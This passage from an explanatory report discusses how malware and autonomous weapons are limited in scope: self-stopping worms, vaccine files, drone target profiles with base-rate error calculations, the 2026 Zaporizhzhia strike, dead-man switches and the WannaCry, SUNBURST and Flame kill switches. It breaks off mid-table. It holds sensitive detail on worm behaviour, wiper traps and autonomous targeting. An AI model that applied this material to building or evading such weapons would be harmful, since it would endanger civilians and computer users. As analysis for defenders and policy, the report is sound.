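Another approach is for each copy to estimate when the worm as a whole has spread far enough. Ma, Voelker and Savage studied this in *Self-Stopping Worms* (2005). They warned that a worm could become harder to detect by going quiet once it had infected most of the vulnerable machines, since defenders usually find infected machines because those machines keep probing for new victims long after the outbreak has peaked. A copy can estimate that point from its own attempts to spread, because more of them reach already infected machines as the worm spreads. In their models and simulations, copies could stop this way without coordinating with each other or sending extra traffic.

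The result assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, so that each copy sees a fair sample of the population, and that copies reliably recognise existing infections. Code Red II broke the first assumption, since it sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address and the rest to addresses near its own. With that targeting, a copy on a heavily infected office network would wrongly register the whole internet as saturated when only the local network was.

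A more basic problem with self-stopping as a scope limiter is that the worm stops copying itself only after it has infected most of the machines it could infect. Stopping therefore reduces traffic but leaves the number of victims almost unchanged. It could even harm victims, because they would have fewer signs that their machines needed cleaning.

### Checks that defenders turned into vaccines

Morris's fear of false replies was reasonable. Defenders have repeatedly used a program's own checks to stop it.

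CERT/CC's *"Code Red" Worm Exploiting Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* describes one such check, the first Code Red's search for a "notworm" file. Administrators noticed it within days. On a mailing list that July, one asked whether creating the file would work as a stopgap, and Ziehe (2001) replied that he believed so. He had concluded from a published analysis that the worm never created the file itself, so the file's only purpose could be as a "vaccine" for certain sites. If he was right, somebody had wanted to protect particular machines, and anyone who read the analysis could now protect their own the same way.

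Paul tested the notworm file by accident. He first reported that a dormant Code Red stayed dormant, then withdrew the claim when he realised the file had been on his test machine all along. He compared this to using "a dirty petri dish".

The vaccine file was a narrow defence because it left the flaw in the web server open. A few days later, Code Red II came in through the same flaw and checked for a different marker, which it kept in memory under its own name. In a message quoted by Russell (2001), Roger Thompson described a variant from that August in which someone had replaced the text "CodeRedII" with underscores. Thompson took this as an attempt to fool security software that searched for the name, but a small edit of this kind would also defeat a vaccine that relied on it.

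NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017, prompted a similar response. The program checked the Windows folder for a file with its own name, and researchers quickly advised people to create one. The file protected only the machine it was on. Halting the program elsewhere would have required a stop signal from outside.

In 2013 Xu, Zhang, Gu and Lin showed that much of this work could be automated. Their system, AutoVac, ran samples of malicious software, recorded which files and other system resources each one checked for, and identified those that would make it stop. AutoVac then placed the same resources on clean machines as vaccines. The team reported working vaccines for many families, including Conficker and Zeus, which steals banking details. Some of the checks AutoVac found prevented the software from infecting a machine twice and others selected the intended targets, and defenders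 could use both kinds.

A check for an existing copy is difficult to hide because every copy must be able to run it, so anyone who captures a copy can study the check and learn how to satisfy it. Once one analyst has read the code, a capable enemy can vaccinate every machine it owns, and the program will stop on those machines even though they hold no copy. The operator can change the marker in a new release, which protects only the new copies, or make the program ignore the marker some of the time, as Morris did.

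## Target recognition as a limit on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon recognizes a target by comparing measurements of the physical world with a stored description, called a target profile. The profile may consist of radio signals, physical measurements or the contents of a trained neural network. A program can check a file name exactly, but a weapon's measurements never match its target profile perfectly, so the designer has to decide how close the match must be.

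### Radar pulses, hot metal and pictures

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, attacks radars. Its target profile is a library of radar signals. A receiver measures properties such as frequency, pulse length and the gap between pulses, and software compares them with the library. Harpy dives at the source of a matching signal. If it finds no match, it keeps circling until its flight time runs out, then destroys itself. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so the profile separates military from civilian equipment well. But it contains nothing about the radar's surroundings, so a radar on a hospital roof would also match.

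Sensor-fuzed munitions, such as the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, search for armoured vehicles. Each artillery shell releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall and scan the ground in a narrowing spiral. Infrared sensors detect objects warmer than their background, while a radar or laser measures size and shape. If an object matches the target criteria, the submunition fires a slug of metal into its roof. If it finds no match, it self-destructs. Size and heat only loosely distinguish a tank from other vehicles, since a lorry with its engine running is also large and warm.

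Recent drones recognise classes of object with a neural network that engineers have trained on labelled pictures. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, as saying that Russia's AI-equipped drones usually run YOLOv5, an open-source program. YOLOv5 gives each object it finds a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score, and the designer sets the score above which the weapon attacks. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov's example of an instruction to such a drone: fly that way and attack the first warehouse that looks like this.

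Operators can change the classes of target a drone recognises without changing the drone. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes the Russian V2U as searching for targets that match stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. Gwara Media reported that Russian troops used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

A learned profile is also harder to inspect than a list of conditions. Analysts could read each of Stuxnet's checks in its code. Someone who captures a drone's computer may find the label "tank" but can't tell from it which tractors the network would also classify as tanks. An object unlike anything in the training pictures can still score highly on the nearest class, so the weapon may mistake it for a target.

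### Why a good classifier can hit mostly civilians

Suppose that several drones search an area with 5 enemy vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones. Their classifier detects 90% of the enemy vehicles and wrongly accepts 1% of the civilian ones. If the drones examine every vehicle once and have enough warheads, the expected results are:

- correct engagements = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- wrong engagements = 2,000 × 0.01 = 20

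The classifier judges 99% of civilian vehicles correctly, but about 82% of the engagements hit civilian vehicles. The 1% error rate is the chance that the software accepts a given civilian vehicle as a target. A commander needs to know the chance that an accepted vehicle is civilian, which also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

To make 95% of the engagements correct, the developer would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,400. To show this with 95% confidence by trials alone, the developer would have to test the classifier on about 25,000 civilian vehicles without it accepting any as a target.

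Limits on area, time and number can reduce the harm without improving the classifier. Suppose the enemy vehicles are parked and intelligence places all five in one tenth of the area. If civilian traffic is spread evenly, restricting the search to that tenth leaves 200 civilian vehicles. If the 2,000 civilian vehicles also pass through at a steady rate over four hours, limiting the search to one hour cuts the 200 to 50.

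| Limits | Civilian vehicles in the search | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 4.5 | 20 | 82% |
| One tenth of the area | 200 | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
| One tenth of the area, one hour | 50 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| At most two engagements | 2,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 82% |
| All three limits | 50 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% |

The area limit improves the odds only because the operator knows where the targets are. A tenth of the area chosen at random would contain half an enemy vehicle on average, and 82% of the engagements would still be wrong. Sensor-fuzed shells have a very strict area limit. Each BONUS submunition searches at most 32,000 square metres, roughly a circle 200 metres across, so somebody has to locate the tank before firing. If the 2,000 civilian vehicles were spread over 100 square kilometres, each circle would contain 0.64 of them on average.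 With the same 1% error, about one submunition in 150 would hit a civilian vehicle.

A time limit also restricts how many times a loitering weapon examines the same vehicle. If it looks ten times and its errors are independent, the chance of mistaking a given civilian vehicle for a target rises from 1% to 9.6%, which would produce 191 wrong engagements instead of 20. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a weapon that rejects a car on the first look will often reject it on later looks for the same reason.

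Capping the number of engagements limits the total damage, though it doesn't change the chance that any one engagement is a mistake. The cap matters because classifiers tend to repeat the same mistake. An average of 20 wrong acceptances may mean that the software confuses one model of farm lorry with a rocket launcher and accepts all 20 of those lorries as targets. In a district where farmers favour that model, the number could be 200, but a weapon with a cap of two could still attack only two. A drone that carries one warhead has a cap of one, but an operator who launches 30 of them raises the total to 30.

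### Snow, camouflage and decoys

The example uses fixed rates of 90% for detection and 1% for false acceptance, but real rates change with the weather, the camera angle and the enemy's countermeasures. In 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps for Maven, the Pentagon's image recognition software. Human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. If snow cut detection in the example to 30% and left false acceptance at 1%, the drones would hit 1.5 enemy vehicles and 20 civilian ones, and 93% of engagements would be wrong. Hiding the real targets makes a search more dangerous to everyone else, because a weapon that doesn't find them keeps searching.

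A change of viewpoint can also make target recognition unreliable. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Requiring higher confidence before an attack offers little protection against such errors, because the confidence score itself is wrong.

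People can also defeat a classifier by moving in ways it hasn't seen. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres and two hid under a cardboard box.

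All these results concern missed or misidentified targets. They don't include the rate at which the software accepted civilian objects, the most important number for a limiter. Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in September 2026 that had a similar gap. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Like the RAF's Brimstone trials, these tests measured whether the weapon hit a target the operator wanted to hit, so a drone that would also attack a delivery van could pass.

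The combat evidence of wrong acceptances is limited to individual cases. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Decoys are meant to cause this kind of error. An inflatable tank in an empty field wastes an expensive weapon, but one beside a house may draw the weapon to the house.

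Defenders can also make real objects harder to recognise. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

In *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, Levytska (2026) reported Beskrestnov's warning on 3 July that Russia was using a new, autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone built largely of plywood. Beskrestnov added that a drone detector "no longer saves you", since the new version gives off no radio signal.

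On 6 July, about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the city without transmitting. The New York Times investigated the attack and published its findings on 24 August. According to Hindustan Times' account of the investigation, operators had launched the drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line, and the software on one of them then selected what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, flew into the side of a block of flats and exploded close to people who had taken shelter. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, an accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

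In the first official statement, made that day, Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional administration, said instead that the drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there, according to Glavcom's *Російський дрон вдарив по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. He reported two dead, a woman of 18 and a man of 41, and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The death of one of the wounded would explain the later toll. The disagreement over the point of impact matters more, because the attack could have been successful if the drone exploded on the forecourt, but it missed if it hit a neighbouring building. The later account is more detailed and draws on people who examined the wreckage.

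Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out why Ukrainian investigators think the drones were fully autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so specialists could view the stored terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They also examined code that, they said, showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*.

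Much of this remains inference. As Rzeczpospolita points out, a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone selects its own target, because it could be following a preset route. The code is better evidence, but the descriptions of it come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia hasn't publicly confirmed their account. The code also doesn't show what target the software had selected on this flight. The drone hit a wall on the way, so its point of impact doesn't identify its target. Meduza notes that reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

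Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The evidence that Russia was testing such drones is strong. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* had already reported in April 2026 that the V2U had no parts for operator control and selected targets independently. The evidence about the last seconds of the flight on 6 July is much weaker, and similar evidence may become harder to get. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), Beskrestnov said that a Molniya shot down that week had a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover.

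If the investigators are right, the target check may have worked as its designers intended. Russian operators sent the drone to a petrol station, and its software looked for objects found at petrol stations. The three people died because the drone failed to clear a building. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them, because a target check tests only the object at the end of the flight path.

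Ukraine has tested autonomous targeting too. Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said its drones had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. His claim is about his own side's weapons and comes with no count of launches. If it is correct, the choice of where to search is probably a large part of the reason. A fuel tank at a military depot can look the same as one behind a civilian petrol station, so the image alone can't show who uses the fuel.

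### What a profile can't describe

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that this problem is most serious when the target is a person. A profile describes only what sensors can detect, but the law of war also protects people because of their situation. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are no longer lawful targets, even though their uniforms and body heat are unchanged. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that the technology can't understand "the contextual signals" the way a human does (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*).

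Better image recognition doesn't answer this objection. If a drone that recognises enemy uniforms perfectly finds 100 soldiers after a bombardment, and 15 of them are badly wounded or trying to surrender, it will accept all 100 as targets and be wrong about those 15. Developers could train a network to recognise raised hands, but a wounded man lying still may look like a rifleman taking aim, and soldiers who learned which pose stops the weapon could fake it.

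A person's status can also change between launch and strike, and civilians can enter the area, as Outlook India points out. The operator may not know which object the weapon will hit, or when, and so may not know when to check again.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that operators can restrict them to military objects. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion column, argues that such weapons aren't necessarily unlawful and could attack legitimate targets more precisely. It gives no performance data, but the base-rate calculation supports the reply in a narrow case. If there are no civilian vehicles in the search area, the expected number of wrong engagements is zero whatever the false-acceptance rate. A Harpy searching for air-defence radars in an empty desert, or a weapon searching for warships far from shipping lanes, comes close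 to meeting this condition.

This reply is convincing for objects that are military by nature, as long as the area stays empty until the weapon strikes or shuts down. It doesn't fully answer the ICRC's objection, because the crews of radars and warships may surrender, but such cases should be much rarer than among soldiers on foot. The profile also has to describe something military, and a narrow profile may not. "Propane tank" is a narrow class, but in Zaporizhzhia it apparently described civilian property in the middle of a city.

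## Dead-man switches and remote stop commands

Operators need a link to the weapon to act on anything they learn after launch. A remote stop command is a message sent over that link to halt or remove the weapon. A dead-man switch does the same when messages stop arriving, like the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

A dead-man switch can serve as a scope limiter by stopping a weapon when it loses contact with its operator. In the opposite design, losing contact sets off an attack, which deters defenders from cutting the operator off.

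### Switches that strike

Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm from November 2025, is a recent example of the attacking design, though the published code fits that label only loosely. It spread through npm, a public library from which programmers download JavaScript packages. It stole access tokens, which log a program in to an online service, and posted them in public folders on the code-hosting site GitHub. It then used its victims' npm accounts to infect more packages. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, which together had over 20 million downloads a week.

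GitLab (2025), which competes with GitHub in code hosting, reported that the worm continuously monitors its access to GitHub and npm and has a "dead man's switch" that destroys the user's files if the worm loses access to both at once. GitLab warned that if GitHub deleted the worm's folders or npm cancelled the stolen tokens in bulk, thousands of infected machines could destroy their data simultaneously.

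The code GitLab published fits a narrower description. The function looks for a working GitHub login, then for a token stolen from another victim, then for an npm token. If it finds none, it deletes the user's files and quits. The function has no timer or loop. Datadog Security Labs likewise describes the deletion as a last resort for a worm that can neither copy itself nor send out stolen data.

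On this reading, cancelling tokens en masse would endanger machines where the worm was still running or that it reached later, but not those where it had finished. The worm could also wipe the computer of someone who had no tokens worth stealing.

A successor in May 2026, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, had a real dead-man switch. According to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), it installed a separate program that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and deleted the user's home directory if GitHub rejected it. On Snyk's description, disconnecting the machine from the network would not have triggered the deletion, because the program would not have received a rejection.

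Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, a software firm's account of how it responded, explains that cancelling a stolen token at once, as is usual, would have erased a developer's files. Snyk advised owners to disable the trap's monitoring program before cancelling the token. The security company Wiz found that the monitor shut itself down after 24 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Microsoft has since described a variant, found in more than 400 packages, that tries to install a similar monitor in some circumstances.

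### A permission that runs out

With a dead-man switch, the operator at launch allows the weapon to act for a time *T*, and each valid message from the operator restarts the clock. If the clock runs out, the weapon stops.

The worst case is that the operator loses contact just after a renewal. The weapon can then carry on for almost the whole of the new period, so:

overrun ≤ T + clock error

Clock error hardly matters in a drone, because even a cheap quartz clock gains or loses less than a second an hour. The error can be much larger in software that relies on the calendar date, as Code Red's return in August 2001 showed, so counting elapsed time is better.

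Every renewal is also an opportunity for a false stop. If a mission needs *n* renewals, and each arrives in time with probability *s* independently of the others, then:

probability of finishing = sⁿ

If *s* = 0.98 and the permission lasts one minute, a 30-minute mission needs 30 messages, counting the one that starts it, and finishes with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the permission lasts ten minutes, the mission needs only three messages and the probability rises to 94%.

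| Permission lasts | Messages needed | Finishes if s = 0.98 | Finishes if s = 0.5 | Flight after contact is lost, at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 55% | about 1 in a billion | up to 3 km |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 89% | 1.6% | up to 15 km |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 94% | 12.5% | up to 30 km |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 98% | 50% | up to 90 km |

When jamming blocks half the messages, a dead-man switch on its strictest setting almost never lets a mission finish. An enemy can therefore stop a drone by blocking its messages until the switch triggers, without having to shoot it down.

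Sending renewals more often than the permission requires makes lost messages less likely to stop the drone early. If the operator sends a message every minute and each one grants ten minutes, the drone stops early only if ten messages in a row fail. If each message has a 50% chance of getting through, the drone finishes its mission about 99% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the operator sends one message every ten minutes. The drone still runs for at most ten minutes after the operator stops sending renewals.

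A jammer that transmits continuously blocks all ten messages, so the extra ones don't help against it. It needs at most *T* to stop the weapon, and *T* is also the longest the weapon can act after its operator loses contact. Each minute added to the permission therefore helps protect the mission from short bursts of jamming, but also lets the weapon act for up to a minute longer without contact.

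The weapon must also tell real messages from false ones. An enemy who could forge renewals, or record and replay them, could keep a stray weapon flying over its operator's own troops. A digital signature and a serial number on each message prevent both, unless the enemy obtains the signing key.

### What a drone does when the link drops

An aircraft can't simply stop, so before take-off people choose a lost-link rule, the manoeuvre the drone will carry out if it loses contact.

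| Rule | What it needs | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | A good position estimate | An abandoned mission |
| Circle and wait | Fuel and clear airspace | A drone that stays in one place |
| Land | Safe ground below | A drone to capture |
| Self-destruct | Nobody underneath | A destroyed drone |

Returning to base is risky if the enemy is also spoofing satellite positions, because the drone may fly to the wrong place. Designers can combine the rules, for example by having the drone circle for five minutes in case the link recovers, then fly home. Waiting is often enough, because losing contact is routine and operators nearly always regain control soon afterwards, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010).

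The best-known failure of a lost-link rule occurred on 2 August 2010, when the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter flew about 23 miles to the north-northwest and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington.

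An unmanned Navy helicopter was out of control for roughly 30 minutes, according to ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011), and apparently carried no weapons. NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space* cites a Navy spokesman who put it about 40 miles from Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, then landed the helicopter.

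Accounts differ on what the Fire Scout should have done. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says that it was programmed to circle, while Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says that it was programmed to land. The most direct source is Commander Danny Hernandez of the Navy. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes him as saying that the aircraft should have returned to the airfield immediately and landed, but that this "did not happen as planned."

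The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the helicopter abandoned the routine. In a correct design, a late command would only restart the timer, and the routine would begin when the timer next ran out. Here the routine apparently never began again, so only fuel limited the overrun.

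A lost-link routine runs only when contact fails, so its reliability should be measured per lost link, not per flight hour. The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but if the link had failed 20 times in those hours, one failure of the routine would be a failure rate of 5%.

In September 2009, a US fighter shot down an MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan after operators lost control of it and it failed to follow its safety procedures. It would otherwise have crossed the border into a neighbouring country. The Fire Scout's built-in limiter had also failed, and people had to stop that aircraft from outside, using a spare ground station in Maryland.

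Operators can also trigger a self-destruct command by accident. On the frigate USS Halyburton, a Fire Scout operator's headset cord touched the space bar of a keyboard and started the helicopter's self-destruct countdown, according to a Pentagon test report quoted by UAS Vision. The software was treating the space bar as the enter key. Fox News' *Single keystroke nearly self-destructs unmanned Navy copter* explains that self-destruction required several more steps, and the helicopter survived. According to the same test report, the Fire Scout completed only 29 of its 58 assigned missions on that ship, and an unreliable data link was among the causes of delayed launches. If an aircraft with such a link needed frequently renewed permission to keep operating, it would also have many false stops.

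### Keeping the target after the link is gone

Jamming is so common in Ukraine that a drone that stopped whenever it lost contact would seldom hit anything. Both sides have instead adopted last-mile autonomy, in which onboard software controls the last part of the attack. The software tracks a chosen target and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the link.

The pilot usually still flies the drone to the area and picks the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says that on long-range drones, the on-board computer takes over from manual guidance for the final approach (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). A video that Russian forces intercepted from a small Ukrainian drone shows it locking on and continuing its attack after the signal fails (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming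 in new footage*).

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex described a 20 km strike on what looked like a Russian tank and said, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

The use of such software has grown quickly. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst, estimated that AI guided about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought, or 0.5%, and said the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). That would have been about a million drones. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 on small quadcopters and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

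The Hornet is a US-designed attack drone with a range of over 200 km. By September 2026, Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of them in three months. A defence source confirmed this to Janes (2026) and said that most of the strikes used AI guidance. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May. The two figures can't be combined into a hit rate because they cover different months and analysts could assess only some of the strikes.

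Breaking Defense estimated in early 2025 that AI-assisted drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remote-controlled ones. The figure is not a test result, but if it is right, remote-controlled drones were hitting at most a third of the time, because a hit rate can't exceed 100%.

In Ukraine's official tests of September 2026, the minimum distance for locking on was 500 metres. A drone flying at 25 m/s covers that in 20 seconds, so the operator may have no control for about that long. If the pilot chose the target and the software only follows it, the weapon acts without permission for about 20 seconds, which is less than in any row of the permission table.

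Suppose that in one attack out of 200, something appears during the 20-second approach that would make a pilot call it off, such as a bus pulling up beside the target. In 10,000 attacks, that would happen 50 times, and with the link down the pilot couldn't stop the drone. On the other hand, a drone without last-mile autonomy crashes somewhere when the enemy jams it, possibly with a live warhead, so the software may prevent some accidental deaths. There is no public count of either kind of accident, so it isn't known which effect is larger.

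The 20-second limit also depends on the software keeping the same target. If smoke hides the vehicle while the link is down, the drone needs a rule to follow. It can destroy itself, fly on in a straight line or search for something similar. If it searches, the software is choosing the target, and the drone can keep operating without permission until its battery runs out. Janes describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously, so the Hornet may already have the parts for such a search. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no radio link at all, so they flew the whole way without an operator.

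### A stop switch that anyone could buy

The best-known remote stop in software was in the WannaCry worm, whose creators may not have intended it. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It spread around the world on 12 May 2017, using an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. In Britain it disabled hospital computer systems and forced the cancellation of major operations, according to Hackaday's *Global Cyber Attack Halted* (2017).

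Each copy of the worm tried to connect to a web domain with a long, meaningless name before it spread or encrypted anything. Nobody had registered the domain, so the attempt failed and the worm continued. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins, who blogs as MalwareTech, noticed the domain and registered it. He describes that Friday's events in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017).

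Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) explains that researchers often register domains that malware tries to contact so they can measure an outbreak. When Hutchins registered the domain WannaCry was trying to contact, the connection attempts began to succeed and the worm stopped spreading. In a tweet reproduced by IBTimes India, he admitted that he had not known registering the domain would stop the worm until after he had done it. Registering the domain did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

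Researchers disagree about why WannaCry checked for an unregistered domain. HotHardware's *Security Researcher Temporarily Stops WannaCry Global Ransomware Attack Dead In Its Tracks* presents the check as a deliberate stop switch, in case the author wanted to end the outbreak. Hackaday reports a later view, that the worm was testing whether an analyst was running it in a simulated environment. Some of these environments answer every connection request, so an answer from an unregistered domain would reveal the simulation. This explanation is more convincing, because an author who wanted a private stop switch had little reason to let anyone trigger it by buying a domain name.

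Unlike a dead-man switch, WannaCry continued if it got no reply. It would therefore run as usual on a machine that had no internet access or was behind a security filter that blocked the domain as malicious. Attackers also tried to restart the outbreak by flooding the domain with traffic from hijacked devices, but the domain stayed online. If they had succeeded, every copy that started during the outage would have spread and encrypted files again.

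The switch also worked only on copies that checked that domain. On 14 May a variant appeared with a domain that differed by two letters. The researcher msuiche (2017) registered the new domain the same day, as he describes in *WannaCry New Variants Detected*. A day later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported registering a domain used by another sample and seeing one connection a second. At that rate, a day's delay would have left about 86,000 more connection attempts unanswered, although one machine may make several.

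### SUNBURST and Flame

In December 2020, defenders deliberately used a similar switch against SUNBURST, a back door hidden in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management product. The updates went out between March and June of that year. After a waiting period, each copy of the back door looked up a domain that its operators controlled.

The security company FireEye found that SUNBURST could be made to shut down permanently by the IP address this lookup returned. Duo reports that the program contained about a dozen ranges of addresses that triggered the shutdown. According to Computer Weekly, FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to take over the domain and point it to an address in one of those ranges. The method resembled the vaccine files that stopped Code Red, except that one change to the domain could stop copies of SUNBURST everywhere.

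KrebsOnSecurity (2020) published FireEye's first statement about the switch on 16 December. The same day, Cisco Talos removed the domain from its list of blocked sites, because blocking it would have kept the stop signal from reaching customers' networks. Security teams normally block such domains at once, so this kind of switch works only if defenders tell each other about it.

The switch came nine months after the first infected updates, too late for the most valuable targets. FireEye warned that in the intrusions it had seen, the attackers had moved quickly to set up other ways into the network. It said the switch "will not remove the actor" from those networks, in a statement carried by Vumetric's *Killswitch Found for Malware Used in SolarWinds Hack* (2020). The attackers had added other tools on selected networks, including a separate back door called Teardrop, according to SecurityWeek.

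The operators of Flame, a spying program exposed in 2012, ordered its removal themselves. Around the start of June, a few days after security companies publicly described it, some of its control servers sent infected computers a removal module. Symantec captured the order on computers it had deliberately infected to watch the program. The module deleted a long list of files and then overwrote the disk with random characters, according to The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012).

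The latest version of the module dated from 9 May, according to IT World Canada, so Flame's operators had it ready almost three weeks before the publicity. Flame also had a built-in removal feature named SUICIDE, and Symantec didn't know why the operators hadn't used it. Overwriting the disk makes the deleted files harder for investigators to recover, so the aim was probably to destroy evidence rather than to spare the victims.

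The removal order reached only part of the network. Modern Ghana's *Flame malware makers send suicide code* reports that security companies had already taken over some of Flame's control servers. The operators still held at least a few, which let them reach a specific set of machines, according to Symantec's account in Legal Insurrection's *Flame commits (partial) suicide*. By seizing the other servers, defenders had stopped the operators from using them both to spy and to remove the program.

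| Switch | Who could use it | What it stopped | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's domain | Whoever registered it first | New copies that could reach the domain | Encrypted files and the flaw in Windows |
| SUNBURST's domain | Whoever controlled the domain | Copies that still looked it up | Other back doors |
| Flame's removal module | Operators with a working control server | Copies that contacted that server | Copies that reported to seized servers |

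Flame's module removed the program, while the two domains could only halt one. But the module relied on a single order, which affected only the copies that received it. Every new copy of WannaCry checked the domain when it started, so that switch also covered later infections.

That difference is decisive for a fast worm. If an order removes 99% of 100,000 copies, the remaining 1,000 can restore the total in fewer than seven doublings. This takes about two and a half hours if the cleaned machines are still vulnerable and the worm doubles every 23 minutes, as Code Red did at first. The problem was smaller for Flame, which spread only when its operators ordered it to.

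An expiring permission would have stopped the copies of Flame that the stop command didn't reach. If each copy had needed a signed message every month to keep running, those reporting to seized servers would have stopped within a month. But the copy on a laptop left off over a long holiday would have stopped too, and defenders could have ended all the spying by seizing every server and waiting for the permissions to expire.

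## What happens to limiters when others reuse the software

An expiring permission, like any other limiter, restricts only the copies that contain it, and the first owner may never find out that somebody has built a version without it. In *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (2014), ESET researchers Cobb and Lee compare malicious code with rocks, arrows and throwing spears, which the enemy can pick up and reuse. Software is worse in this respect because whoever picks it up can make any number of copies.

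### From an idea to a whole tool

How much of a limiter survives depends on what the new user takes. Stuxnet showed others that USB sticks could carry an attack into an isolated plant, which few people had believed before. It also gave them techniques. Cobb and Lee credit its developers with pioneering the use of stolen certificates, which made the program look like the work of a trusted company. By 2014 criminals were routinely doing the same with programs that steal banking details. They didn't need Stuxnet's code for this, so its target checks and stop date didn't limit them.

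An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software to get into a machine. In a cyber weapon it is separate from the payload, so someone who reuses only the exploit doesn't get the checks written into the payload. Only someone who takes the whole tool gets its limiters, and they can choose which ones to keep.

| What others reuse | Example | What remains of the original limits |
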